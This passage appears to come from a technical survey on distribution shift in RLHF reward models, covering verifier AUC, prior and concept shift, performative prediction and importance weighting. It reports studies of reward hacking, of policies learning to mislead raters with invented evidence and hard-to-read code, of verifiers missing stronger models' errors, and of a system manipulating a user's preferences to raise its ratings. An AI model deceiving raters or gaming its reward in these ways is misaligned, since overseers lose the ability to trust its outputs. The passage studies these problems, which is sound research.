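The experiment closest to ordinary RLHF uses GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. F is the required format, with the final answer in a box, and M is correctness. The researchers trained a Qwen2.5 model with direct preference optimization, which fits the policy directly to pairs of better and worse responses. They built the pairs by ranking responses on learned scores for format and correctness, and tested the model on 500 problems.

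| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers both correct and boxed | 0.302 | 0.647 |
| Boxed answers | 0.42 | 0.98 |
| Correct answers, boxed or not | 0.601 | 0.648 |
| Failures that are boxed (q) | 0.16 | 0.96 |
| AUC of a perfect format checker | 0.922 | 0.519 |
| AUC of the learned format checker | 0.919 | 0.506 |
| A_own of the learned format checker | 0.997 | 0.995 |

The success rate more than doubled, mostly because the model learned to box answers that it was already getting right. Nearly all of its remaining failures are boxed but wrong, which a format checker cannot distinguish from correct answers. The perfect checker's AUC therefore fell almost to chance, although it judged format as accurately as before. The rise in q from 0.16 to 0.96 is a change in P(x|y), which is direct evidence that the improvement was not a prior shift.

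A developer who monitors only the AUC could draw the wrong conclusion. Cieślak and Łubiński show that once q is at least as large as both the AUC and one minus the AUC, the observed AUC is compatible with any A_own from 0 to 1. The trained GSM8K model is well inside this region. The AUC can also favour the worse of two verifiers. On an engine-design task, a perfect feasibility checker had an AUC of 0.515 after training, while an imperfect learned checker had 0.532 because it also picked up a little information about the other condition.

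Retraining a checker because its AUC has dropped can make it worse. In a third task, language models proposed signal-processing pipelines for heart recordings, and F required a valid pipeline to stay within limits on delay, processor cycles and memory. A simulated developer retrained the checker on fresh responses, labelled by overall success, whenever its AUC dropped by 0.05. This triggered retraining in all four settings, though every checker still judged F perfectly. On the original policy's responses, the average AUC for F itself then fell from 1.000 to 0.719. Relabelling the fresh responses for F alone didn't always prevent the loss, and in one setting the AUC for F still fell to 0.765. The optimized policy rarely violated F any more, so its responses contained too few violations to learn from. Adding responses from the original policy back into the training data prevented the loss.

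These checkers were small, and nobody has yet repeated the retraining study with a verifier the size of a language model. A falling AUC can also indicate a real problem. In one of Cieślak and Łubiński's runs, a design generator trained against the feasibility checker reached a predicted feasibility of 0.9999, but only 1.8% of its designs were feasible. The AUC alone doesn't distinguish this from the harmless case, so someone has to label the failures by cause.

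### Stronger models make less detectable mistakes

The checker in the GSM8K experiment was designed to ignore correctness, but a verifier that does judge correctness can also get worse at catching errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, cites a verifier whose true negative rate (the share of wrong answers it rejects) falls from 0.68 to 0.17 as the model writing the answers gets stronger.

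The figure comes from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which had 15 language models each judge answers written by all 15. The mathematics part used 2,347 problems from eight benchmarks. Each model wrote 64 answers per problem, and the study kept eight, four right and four wrong where possible. The verifier received the problem and the answer but no answer key, reasoned in writing, and judged the answer correct or incorrect. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B.

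This is strong evidence against prior shift between those two models. The true negative rate is computed on wrong answers only, so having fewer of them can't lower it. The comparison also covered only problems on which every model had produced at least one wrong answer, so both models were tested on the same problems. But they made different kinds of mistakes. Weak models contradicted themselves or made other surface errors, while strong models made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it. When a separate language model checked the written solutions, surface errors were less common in those from stronger models.

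Most verifiers accepted over 70% of correct answers. Acceptance rose slightly with the strength of the writer but depended heavily on the difficulty of the problem. According to Gupta and Joshi, the verifiers in this study rejected 49.0% of the correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. If training raises the share of correct answers that come from hard problems, as in the two-problem example above, a verifier's overall acceptance rate could change for that reason alone.

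Zhou and colleagues compared different models, not one policy at different stages of training, and nobody had trained the answering models against these verifiers. The drop also comes from only one verifier and one pair of models, and the verifier belongs to the same family as the stronger model, which might make that model's mistakes look more plausible. Still, the researchers found the same general pattern for nearly every verifier and in all three subject areas. Gupta and Joshi caution that no one has directly measured whether static tests understate how often a policy finds exploitable errors during reinforcement learning. Training a policy against the verifier also rewards errors that the verifier misses, so the drop could well be larger during such training, but this is a guess.

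### What corrections would prior shift permit?

If a shift really is a prior shift, two standard methods correct for it. The first comes from Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*. When the new label frequencies are known, one multiplies each predicted probability by the ratio of new to old frequency and rescales:

P_new(y|x) ∝ P_old(y|x) · P_new(y) / P_old(y).

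For randomly ordered pairs both frequencies are one half, so the formula changes nothing. For a good/bad label, the update adds the same number to the log-odds of every response, namely the change in the log-odds of the label itself. With the GSM8K success rates this is

log(0.647/0.353) − log(0.302/0.698) = 0.61 + 0.84 ≈ 1.44.

An old probability of 20% that a response is good becomes 51%, 50% becomes 81%, and 90% becomes 97%. Anyone who accepts responses with at least an even chance of being good should now accept those with an old probability of 19% or more. *A Flexible and Adaptive Framework for Abstention under Class Imbalance* (Shrikumar, Alexandari and Kundaje, 2018) makes the related point that a threshold for withholding predictions, if tuned on old data, may not be the best one after the frequencies change.

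When the new class frequencies are unknown, Saerens and colleagues estimate them from unlabelled data. Their procedure starts from the old frequencies, updates every predicted probability, averages the results to get new frequencies, and repeats until the frequencies stop changing. In a simulation, they trained a small neural network on equal numbers of two classes and tested it on data where one class made up only 10%. The procedure estimated that class's share at 14.7% and raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achieved with the true frequencies.

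This procedure finds the true frequencies only if the classifier's probabilities are correct for every class, as Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) note in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) reports that temperature scaling, a common way of calibrating neural networks, leaves a systematic bias in their probabilities. A Bradley–Terry reward model doesn't supply a probability for a single response, because its scores have no fixed zero.

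The second method drops the need for calibration. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, treat the classifier as a black box with known error rates. For a verifier that accepts or rejects, let t be the share of good responses it accepts and f the share of bad ones it accepts, both measured on old labelled data. If p is the new share of good responses, then

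share accepted = t · p + f · (1 − p), so p = (share accepted − f) / (t − f).

The developer only has to count how many new responses the verifier accepts. Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the truth, even if the classifier is biased or inaccurate, provided that P(x|y) is unchanged, every label in the new data occurred in the old data, and the equation can be solved, which here means that t and f differ. The developer can then use the estimate of p in the update above or to reweight the old examples for retraining.

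Policy optimization breaks the first condition. Suppose a verifier's acceptance rate for right answers stays at 90%, but its rejection rate for wrong answers has fallen from 68%, when its developer measured it, to 17%. If 65% of the new answers are right, the verifier accepts 88% of all the new answers, and the formula gives an estimate of 96% right. In the four-response example, the formula puts the share of good responses at 73%, 105% and 127% for the three values of β, when the true shares are 55%, 58% and 21%. An estimate above 100% reveals that an assumption has failed, but the 73% estimate is plausible and would be mistaken for a good result.

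The prior-shift correction doesn't work when the true frequency is known either. Before training, 72% of the boxed GSM8K answers were correct (0.302 out of 0.42). Adding 1.44 to the log-odds predicts 92% after training, but the actual figure is 66%. In the four-response example at β = 0.5, the correction would raise the probability that a response scoring 0 is good from 11.8% to 23%, although the tilt leaves it at 11.8%. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) raises the question of whether a stable relation between full inputs and labels remains stable for a coarser summary of the inputs. The relation remains stable for the reward model's own score, within one prompt and under an exact tilt, so the correction changes probabilities that were already right. It isn't stable for the boxed format, where the correction moves the estimate in the wrong direction.

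The log-odds update works well when someone controls only the label frequencies. Pham Van and Tran (*Don't Pick a Winner*, 2026) studied language models that answer questions from retrieved material that may be wrong. They mixed right and wrong versions of the material for the same questions in chosen proportions, so that prior shift held exactly, and gave their system the true proportion. The system, which used the update as one component, beat the best existing method at every mixture, by up to 26 points on a score of correct minus wrong answers.

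One possible extension is to allow for subclasses. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* proposes a method that divides each class into unknown subclasses and assumes that only their frequencies change. This suits the four-response example, where type C has its own score and one can count how often that score appears. The method would help much less if the overrated responses got the same scores as good ones, because unlabelled data couldn't then separate the two.

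Even a valid prior-shift correction would not undo overoptimization. Within a prompt, it adds the same amount to the log-odds of every response, so a wrong answer that scored above a right one still does, and best-of-n sampling picks the same response as before. If the reward is the log-odds, the added constant cancels when dividing by Z(s), and the tilted policy is unchanged. If the reward is the probability, the correction changes the gaps between scores and therefore the tilted policy, but the same response still has the highest score. To stop the policy from favouring type C over type A, a correction has to lower the score of C relative to A, which a single number per prompt can't do.

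## When does the relation between responses and judgements change?

A strict test for concept shift is to have people rejudge a prompt and response from before training and see whether P(y|s, a) has changed. A fall in the reward model's accuracy, or in the share of good-looking answers that are right, is not enough to show concept shift. Either can happen just because the policy now writes different responses.

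A single changed verdict doesn't establish concept shift either, because judges are inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that in two widely used datasets the same annotator rated an identical exchange ("Hello", answered by "Hi there!") at 10, 50 and 100 on separate occasions. All three ratings could come from one very wide distribution that did not change. It takes many judgements to tell noise from concept shift. If the true approval rate for a fixed set of responses fell from 70% before training to 60% afterwards, a developer would need about 350 judgements in each round for an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level.

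### New raters, new guidelines and drifting preferences

The simplest way to change P(y|s, a) is to change the judges. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, human judgements vary with instructions, culture, expertise, fatigue and interface design, among other things. Even if every judge is consistent, the distribution changes when the mix of judges changes. Suppose 80% of experts and 30% of laypeople prefer the more detailed of two answers. If experts make up a fifth of the raters, 40% of the labels favour the detailed answer. If the developer switches to a contractor whose raters are 70% experts, that share rises to 65%. New guidelines can also change the distribution, for example by telling raters to penalize unsupported claims that they used to accept.

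Policy optimization doesn't cause these changes, but they can coincide with it, since a developer who gathers new labels late in a project may have hired new raters by then. The textbook recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to catch labels that change over time.

Individual people's judgements change too. Lambert writes that human preferences "constantly drift". *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins et al., 2025) measured this by asking people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Participants answered 60 comparisons per session, in up to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and the facts about them in a new order each time. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to a repeated comparison changed 6–20% of the time on average. Answers were less stable for comparisons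 with more trade-offs.

That range mixes noise with drift, since it includes people who contradicted themselves within a single session. To look for drift, the researchers fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. Agreement between the models fell as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). They also trained models on one session and tested them on later ones. For the 153 least stable people, errors rose with the number of questions since training in three of four cases. This is some evidence of drift within two weeks, though the drift looks small compared with ordinary inconsistency. Keswani and colleagues add that some of the change may come from fatigue and some from people working out what they think, and that the two can't be distinguished from choices alone.

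A person may also judge the same response differently once they know its consequences. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that judgements collected during a conversation can mislead when the consequences come later. For example, someone might rate advice on a salary negotiation as excellent when they receive it, then as poor after the negotiation fails.

### When the policy influences its judges

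The policy itself can also change people's judgements. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) extends the standard model of sequential decisions so that a person's reward function depends on a cognitive state, which the AI's actions can alter. In its example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob at first rates being shown them −100, but exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates the same action +100. With more than two steps, a system that maximizes Bob's ratings as he gives them will always show him conspiracy theories, because the later ratings outweigh the first. The change in Bob's ratings meets the strict test for concept shift, since he judges an identical action in opposite ways before and after exposure.

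In a basic RLHF run this can't affect the reward model, because the raters finish before policy optimization starts. Carroll and colleagues point out that freezing the reward function causes a different problem, which they call reward lock-in. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when he gave his ratings, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind.

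A model can influence its own labels when the people who use it also supply its later training data. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, cite evidence that biased writing assistants shift their users' opinions on the topic they are writing about. They then analyse what would happen if this influence continued for many rounds. In each round, users pick their favourite among several outputs, the developer retrains the model on the picks, and the users' preferences move part of the way towards the model's average output. When users choose from very many outputs, the retraining step becomes an exponential tilt.

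Suppose, for example, that a model writes two opposite styles equally often, and users pick the first in 55% of comparisons. Each round applies the tilt at unit strength, and users' preferences then move a tenth of the way towards the model's output. After ten rounds, the model writes the first style 98% of the time, and users pick it in 72% of comparisons. The policy has changed how users judge the same pair of texts.

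Wei and colleagues prove that without outside data, an output with a large enough initial lead takes over completely and preferences lock onto it. If the developer mixes in enough fixed reference data each round, the system settles at the same equilibrium whatever its starting point. The theory assumes that preferences drift towards the model's outputs, and how fast this happens in real users is an open question.

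### Labels that depend on something outside the input

Judgements can also depend on a variable z that isn't part of the reward model's input. Then

P(y|s, a) = Σ P(y|s, a, z) · P(z|s, a), summed over the values of z.

The left side changes whenever P(z|s, a) changes, even if the judges' standard stays the same. The earlier message "all tests pass" is an example, where z is whether the model really ran the tests.

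Statisticians call z an omitted variable. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) distinguishes two sources. Some variables lie outside the text, such as who wrote or labelled it. Others are in the text, but the model loses them when it converts the text into its internal representation, a list of numbers. A shift can therefore be a covariate shift given the full text and all outside variables, but not given the representation. This applies to reward models because their output layer computes the score from this representation. If a valid proof and a subtly flawed one have almost the same representation, they get almost the same score, and how often that score is correct depends on how often the policy writes each kind of proof.

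Lin and colleagues bound the damage for a standard correction, which combines importance weights with a prediction of the model's loss. The error in the estimated loss on the new distribution is at most

ρ · C_Y · C_D · K.

C_Y measures how much the omitted variables would improve predictions of the loss, C_D measures how much they would help explain the difference between the two distributions, and ρ measures how strongly these two contributions are correlated. Researchers can estimate K from the data. The product is zero if any factor is zero, so an omitted variable causes bias only if it affects the label and changes with the policy. A rater's mood makes labels noisier, but it causes no such bias if it is unrelated to which policy wrote the response.

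In one test, the researchers used GPT-4.1's performance on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, to estimate how it would do on altered versions. The corrected estimate was too high when the alterations were superficial, such as new numbers, and further off when the alterations changed the logic of the problem. In two other tests, the researchers trained models to allow for omitted variables of various assumed strengths. The best value of ρ · C_Y · C_D was about 0.8 when the sentences differed in the emotion their writers intended, but only 0.06 for hate-speech comments from two websites. The problem can evidently be large or negligible. None of these tests involved a reward model and a policy trained against it, so they don't establish where RLHF falls in this range.

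### The answer depends on how one describes the input

In the earlier four-response example, every response keeps its label, so there is no concept shift given the full text. But an observer who recorded only whether each answer sounds confident would see what looks like concept shift. Under the initial policy, 94% of confident answers are good. This falls to 85% at β = 1, 67% at β = 0.5 and 22% at β = 0.25, as confident wrong answers displace confident right ones. The share of plain answers that are good doesn't change, so the observer would see the relation change only for confident answers.

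The same thing can happen with any partial description t, such as tone, length or format. The share of good responses among those that fit the description is

P(good|s, t) = Σ P(good|s, a) · π(a|s, t), summed over responses a that fit t.

The probability that a response fitting t is good depends on the policy π. It stays fixed when π changes if all the responses that fit t are equally likely to be good, or if their relative frequencies don't change. The confident answers in the example meet neither condition.

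Describing the input in more detail can turn concept shift into covariate shift. If the input includes the date and the rater's identity and state of mind, even preference drift becomes covariate shift, because P(y|s, a, date) stays the same and only the dates change. Calling it covariate shift doesn't make the problem easier. Since no old label has a new date, the importance weights are undefined.

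If x is the full prompt and response, a claim of concept shift based on a summary of the response also requires checking whether the judgement of any particular response has changed.

### The answer also depends on the target

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards: whether an output is correct, whether a human rater with limited time approves it, and the automatic reward used for training, which stands in for the rater. Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models with PPO on two tasks. In QuALITY, the model answers a two-choice question about a long passage and argues for its answer. Thirty-five raters from the freelancing site Upwork could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In APPS, the model writes Python programs. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each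 program and could run their own tests.

The QuALITY experiments used two reward models, a task-specific one trained on judgements of similar arguments and another trained on general chat preferences. For APPS, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests. Raters judged outputs for 250 questions per task.

| | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
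|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| APPS | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. The raters used the full three minutes on QuALITY both times and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so they hadn't become careless. Wen and colleagues found that the trained QuALITY model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the raters' own tests.

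If y is the rater's verdict, this can be pure covariate shift. The same people judged both models' outputs without knowing which model had written them, so they could not apply a different standard to the trained model. Training moved the policy towards outputs that these raters would already have approved. Each output's correctness is also fixed, but the link between verdict and correctness changed because it depends on the mix of outputs. Suppose half the answers are wrong and raters always approve 70% of the right ones. With the false approval rates from the general QuALITY experiment, an approved answer is right 60% of the time before training and 50% afterwards.

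Before training, raters already approved 30–47% of wrong outputs, so their verdicts did not match what a developer who wants correct answers would reward. Policy optimization made this mismatch matter more. Even a reward model that predicted the raters' verdicts perfectly on every possible response would have rewarded the misleading ones. Correcting for covariate shift would only make a reward model better at predicting those verdicts.

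Later work casts doubt on the cause of these results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the QuALITY reward models never received the passage. The policy received only about the first 482 tokens, which weren't enough to determine the answer in about 86–88% of cases. The policy could therefore learn little except how to sound right, because it usually couldn't work out the answer and the reward model couldn't check it.

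Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passage and replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original policy had stayed near 50%. When they withheld the passage again but kept Llama 3.1, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the new model or other changes to the setup explain part of the difference. The APPS experiment also had flaws. It cut off around a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Wen's team replied that they had limited the information deliberately, to reflect realistic supervision.

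Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study or test the task-specific reward model with the full passage. Their work makes the original results weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF misleads people. The human error rates remain valid for those particular outputs, and they illustrate how a verdict can become less informative without any change in the raters.

The missing passage also works like an omitted variable. Each question belongs to one passage, so whether a given answer is correct never changed. But a reward model that doesn't see the passage can judge an argument only by how convincing it sounds, and the share of convincing arguments that are right depends on the policy, as it did for confident answers.

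### Performative prediction and strategic classification

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives a general theory of models that change the data they face. D(θ) is the distribution of inputs and labels that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. In the paper's simplest example, a model predicts coin flips from a feature x that is either 1 or −1. The model gives heads a probability of 1/2 + θx, but the true probability is 1/2 + μx + εθx, so the prediction changes the coin's bias. This is concept shift by the strict test, because P(y|x) depends on θ.

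With μ = ε = 0.2, the best θ would be 0.2 if predictions had no effect. But deploying that model moves the coin, and retraining on the new flips gives 0.24, then 0.248, and eventually 0.25, where the model correctly predicts 75% heads when x = 1. Perdomo and colleagues call this model performatively stable, because retraining no longer changes it. However, θ = 1/3 has a lower squared error (0.183 against 0.188). It predicts 83% heads when the true figure is 77%, but deploying it pushes the coin further from even odds, which makes the flips easier to predict. A model judged on accuracy can therefore score better by making people more predictable, much as a system judged on Bob's ratings scores better by changing Bob.

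Much of the theory concerns when repeated retraining converges. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) summarizes earlier results showing that it does if the loss is strongly convex and the model influences the population only weakly. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) finds that stability can always be achieved efficiently if the learner may choose at random among several models. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) extends the framework to language-model systems whose updates change their own future training data. Stability doesn't guarantee a good outcome, because preferences that have become fixed on a single style, as in the theory of Wei and colleagues, are also at an equilibrium.

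RLHF fits this framework, and on the simplest account only the inputs change in response to the model. The closest parallel is strategic classification, which Perdomo and colleagues treat as a special case, where people change their features to get a favourable decision. *Model Transferability with Responsive Decision Subjects* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a loan applicant who sees that a model penalizes debt more than it rewards savings, and uses $20,000 of savings to pay off debt.

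Researchers disagree somewhat about what stays fixed in strategic classification. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, describe it as a change in P(x) with P(y|x) stable. Chen and colleagues assume the same in their own model, but note that in the classic version, people's true qualifications stay the same when their features change. These assumptions aren't equivalent. For example, 100 qualified applicants might hold a certificate while 100 unqualified ones don't. If 50 of the unqualified applicants earn the certificate without learning anything, the share of certificate holders who are qualified falls from 100% to 67%, so P(y|x) has changed. If earning it makes them qualified, the share stays at 100%.

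Whether P(y|x) stays fixed for a reward model depends on how the input x is described. If x is the full text, a policy that copies a good answer has written a good answer, so P(y|x) stays fixed. If x is only the tone, P(y|x) can change, because the policy can copy the confidence of good answers without being correct.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues study the opposite case, in which P(x) stays fixed and the prediction affects the label. A lender who predicts a high risk of default charges more interest, which makes default more likely. A model trained on data from one lending system will then be wrong under another. When the prediction's effect on the label is linear, the extra loss grows with the square of the effect's strength and with the mean squared difference between the two systems' predictions. The old prediction is in effect an omitted variable. Including it as an input makes the relation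 between inputs and label stable again, but that relation can be impossible to estimate. If the old system always gave the same prediction for the same features, the data contain no similar applicants who received different predictions. Some randomness in the predictions solves this. In RLHF, the same problem could arise if raters saw the reward model's score beside each response and it influenced their ratings.

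### Why concept shift calls for new labels

If P(y|s, a) has changed, unlabelled responses can't show how, because they are samples from P(s) π(a|s), which doesn't include P(y|s, a). The same responses could occur whether raters have become stricter or more lenient, so no algorithm can tell the two cases apart from unlabelled responses alone. Reweighting the old labels doesn't help either. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call such problems intractable without structural knowledge of the shift.

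A developer who knows how the relation changed can sometimes correct for it without new labels. If only the mix of raters has changed and the old data record who gave each label, the developer can reweight the old labels by rater group. In the earlier example, where the share of experts rises from 20% to 70%, each expert's label gets a weight of 3.5 and each layperson's gets 0.375, and the reweighted data give the correct new figure of 65%.

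Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025), in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, prove a more general result for classifiers whose predictions change the labels. They assume that a label's probability after deployment is a linear function of its probability before, with constants that depend on the prediction. In their medical example, a pessimistic prognosis causes stress, which raises the probability of disease progression from p to (1 − a)p + a. With a = 0.2, a 50% chance becomes 60%. If the constants are known, a learner can use only data from before deployment to get an unbiased estimate of any classifier's error after deployment.

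The result depends heavily on knowing the constants. If the learner knows them only to within intervals of total width w, then for any learning algorithm, however much old data it has, there is a case in which the algorithm's error rate exceeds the best classifier's by at least w/4, with probability at least one half. If w is 0.4, that is at least 10 percentage points of avoidable error. A developer will rarely know in advance how raters' standards have moved, let alone precisely enough to make w small.

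When preferences drift gradually, it is enough to assume that recent labels are closer to the current standard than old ones. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes a method that gives preference data exponentially less weight as it ages. The method's shortfall from the best achievable result stays bounded in theory, while standard direct preference optimization, which doesn't adjust for age, gets worse as preferences drift. The method still needs recent labels.

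To find out whether the standard has changed, raters should judge old responses again, because only the raters or their circumstances can then differ. New labels meant to repair the reward model should instead cover responses from the current policy. If raters approve fewer of these than of the old responses, that doesn't by itself show that the standard has changed, since the policy may have got worse under the same standard.

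Fresh labels also commit the developer to the raters' current standard, which may not be the right one. If later answers reflect fatigue, the earlier ones may be a better guide. If the policy changed the raters, as in Bob's case, retraining on their new judgements would reward the policy for changing them. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences an AI system should serve. Each either risked encouraging unwanted influence or was so cautious that the system's best option was often to do nothing.

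## How much can importance weighting repair?

When only the policy has changed, importance weighting can reuse the old labels by reweighting them to match the current policy. A response that is three times as likely under the current policy as under the initial policy gets three times the weight in the reward model's loss. In theory, this removes the error that covariate shift causes in a misspecified reward model. However, the weights for whole responses differ by enormous factors, so a handful of labels can determine the fit.

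### The weight for a labelled pair

Write ℓ for the loss on one labelled pair, −log σ(r̂(s, a_w) − r̂(s, a_l)). The developer wants its average over pairs from the current policy but has only pairs from π1. Multiplying and dividing each term of that average by the pair's probability under π1 gives

E_π[ℓ] = E_π1[w · ℓ], where w = [π(a_w|s) / π1(a_w|s)] · [π(a_l|s) / π1(a_l|s)].

The weight has two factors because the policy generated both responses. If π is twice as likely as π1 to generate the winner and half as likely to generate the loser, w is 1.

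A developer can compute these probabilities exactly by running the labelled text through both language models. In most covariate-shift problems, researchers have to estimate the ratio. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses a classifier that separates old inputs from new ones. However, Ackermann and colleagues point out that the method needs the initial policy's probability for every labelled response, which may be unavailable when the preference data come from other models.

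The weighted average loss over N pairs is an unbiased estimate of the loss on π's pairs. As N grows, the reward model that minimizes this average approaches the lowest loss on π's pairs that any parameter setting can reach. Unweighted training generally doesn't, by the inconsistency argument above.

Importance weighting works in the earlier example of response length, where 300 words is ideal and the reward model can only fit a straight line. If the lengths of π1's responses are spread evenly from 100 to 500 words, the best line is flat. If the policy now writes evenly between 300 and 500 words, responses in that range get a weight of 2 and all others get a weight of 0. The weighted line falls by 2 units per hundred words, which correctly steers the policy back towards shorter answers, though the correction discards half the labels. It would be impossible if π1 had never written more than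 300 words, because there would be no long responses to reweight.

Even with unlimited labels, weighting only finds the best reward model available for the current policy. Ackermann and colleagues state that RLHF with corrected reward models need not converge to the optimal policy. For finite data, Ackermann and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the weighted reward model's loss exceeds the best achievable loss by at most

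4W · R_N + W · M · √(2 ln(2/δ) / N).

W is the largest possible weight and M the largest possible loss on a pair. R_N is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the reward models under consideration can fit random noise in N examples. Both terms grow in proportion to W, but the second shrinks only with the square root of N, so if W rises tenfold, it takes a hundred times as many labels to return the second term to its original size.

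### Effective sample size

This bound is pessimistic because it depends on the single largest weight. A more typical measure of the cost is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²,

which is roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise average. If all N weights are equal, n_eff is N. If one weight dwarfs the others, n_eff is close to 1. Since the weights average 1, a large sample has an effective size of about N / E[w²]. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) describes how this relates to the χ²-divergence, another measure of the distance between two distributions: E[w²] equals one plus that divergence. It is also the square of the coverage coefficient from *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*.

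For pairs the loss is worse. The policy draws the two responses independently, so E[w²] for a pair is the square of its value for a single response. The four-response example gives these figures:

| | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest weight on a single response | 4.5 | 13.7 | 38.9 |
| Effective size of 10,000 labelled responses | 6,770 | 2,070 | 330 |
| Effective size of 10,000 labelled pairs | 4,580 | 430 | 11 |

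At β = 0.25, about 1/30 of the data remains for single responses and 1/920 for pairs. About four of the 10,000 pairs consist of two type C responses (confident and wrong), and these carry 60% of the total weight on average. They help little, because comparing two confident wrong answers doesn't train the reward model to rank them below confident right ones. The useful comparisons, about 120 pairs of type A and type C responses, carry a third of the weight.

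### How many labels a given divergence requires

Effective sample size can overstate the problem, because a few very rare, very large weights can dominate E[w²]. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) instead bases the requirement on the KL divergence, L = KL(π ‖ π1). It proves that about e^L samples from π1 are necessary and sufficient for an accurate weighted average, provided that the logarithm of the weight stays close to its mean when the responses come from π. With many fewer samples, weighting will probably get some averages wrong. The simplest example is the average of the weights, which should be 1 but will usually be well below it because the sample lacks the responses with large weights.

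The divergence doubles for pairs, so the number of samples needed is e^(2L), the square of the number for single responses. In the four-response example at β = 0.25, L is 2.7, so importance weighting needs about 15 single responses or 240 pairs. These numbers are small because the example has only four kinds of response.

Real responses are long, and small changes in the probability of each word multiply. Suppose, adapting one of Chatterjee and Diaconis's examples, that a response has 100 positions with two possible words at each. The initial policy picks either word with equal probability, and the current policy picks the first word 70% of the time. This mild change of style adds only 0.08 nats to L at each position, but L is 8.2 over the whole response, so importance weighting needs about 3,700 responses or 14 million pairs. The effective sample size is far worse, at about one per 2.8 million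 single responses.

Ackermann and colleagues trained their reward models on 278,496 pairs. By the e^(2L) rule, that is enough for a divergence of about 6 nats per response. Their plots of summarization runs cover divergences of 60 nats and more, but full weights would require about 10³⁴ pairs even at 40 nats.

A softmax model gives every response a positive probability, but this guarantees only that the importance weights exist. For useful coverage, the dataset must already contain enough of the responses that π now favours. If π1 could have written a response but it was never sampled, it has no label, so there is nothing to reweight.

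Poor coverage can also be hard to detect. If a sample of 100 responses from the four-response example contains no type C, the computed effective sample size at β = 0.25 will be about 33, when the true figure is about 3. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that the estimated variance can mislead in a similar way, since it can fall below any chosen tolerance at a sample size that doesn't depend on how different the two distributions are. They propose checking the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over repeated samples, but they also give an example where this check fails. In it, many outcomes are equally likely under the original distribution, and one of them has about half the probability under the new distribution. Until that outcome is sampled, all the weights are equal and the check doesn't detect the problem. The check would fail in the same way for a policy that has found one rare,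 overrated response.

Estimating how often the policy makes a particular rare mistake can require more data than estimating its average behaviour. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the amount of data needed then depends on the divergence between π1 and the current policy restricted to that mistake. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates and refines this condition. At β = 1, the four-response policy has moved only 0.18 nats, but a developer needs at least on the order of 50 responses to estimate the frequency of type C accurately, because π1 writes type C only once in 50 responses.

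When the sample is too small, *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) suggests either adding samples or reducing the divergence by tempering, which means aiming for a distribution between the old and new ones. Ackermann and colleagues use tempering.

### Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling

Ackermann and colleagues call their method Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling. In theory the reward model would need retraining after every policy update. That would be far too expensive, so they retrain it only occasionally:

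1. Train a reward model on the labelled pairs with equal weights.
2. Train the policy against it with PPO on 100,000 sampled responses, with the usual KL penalty towards π1.
3. Compute the probability of each labelled response under the current policy and under π1.
4. Retrain the reward model on the same pairs with importance weights.
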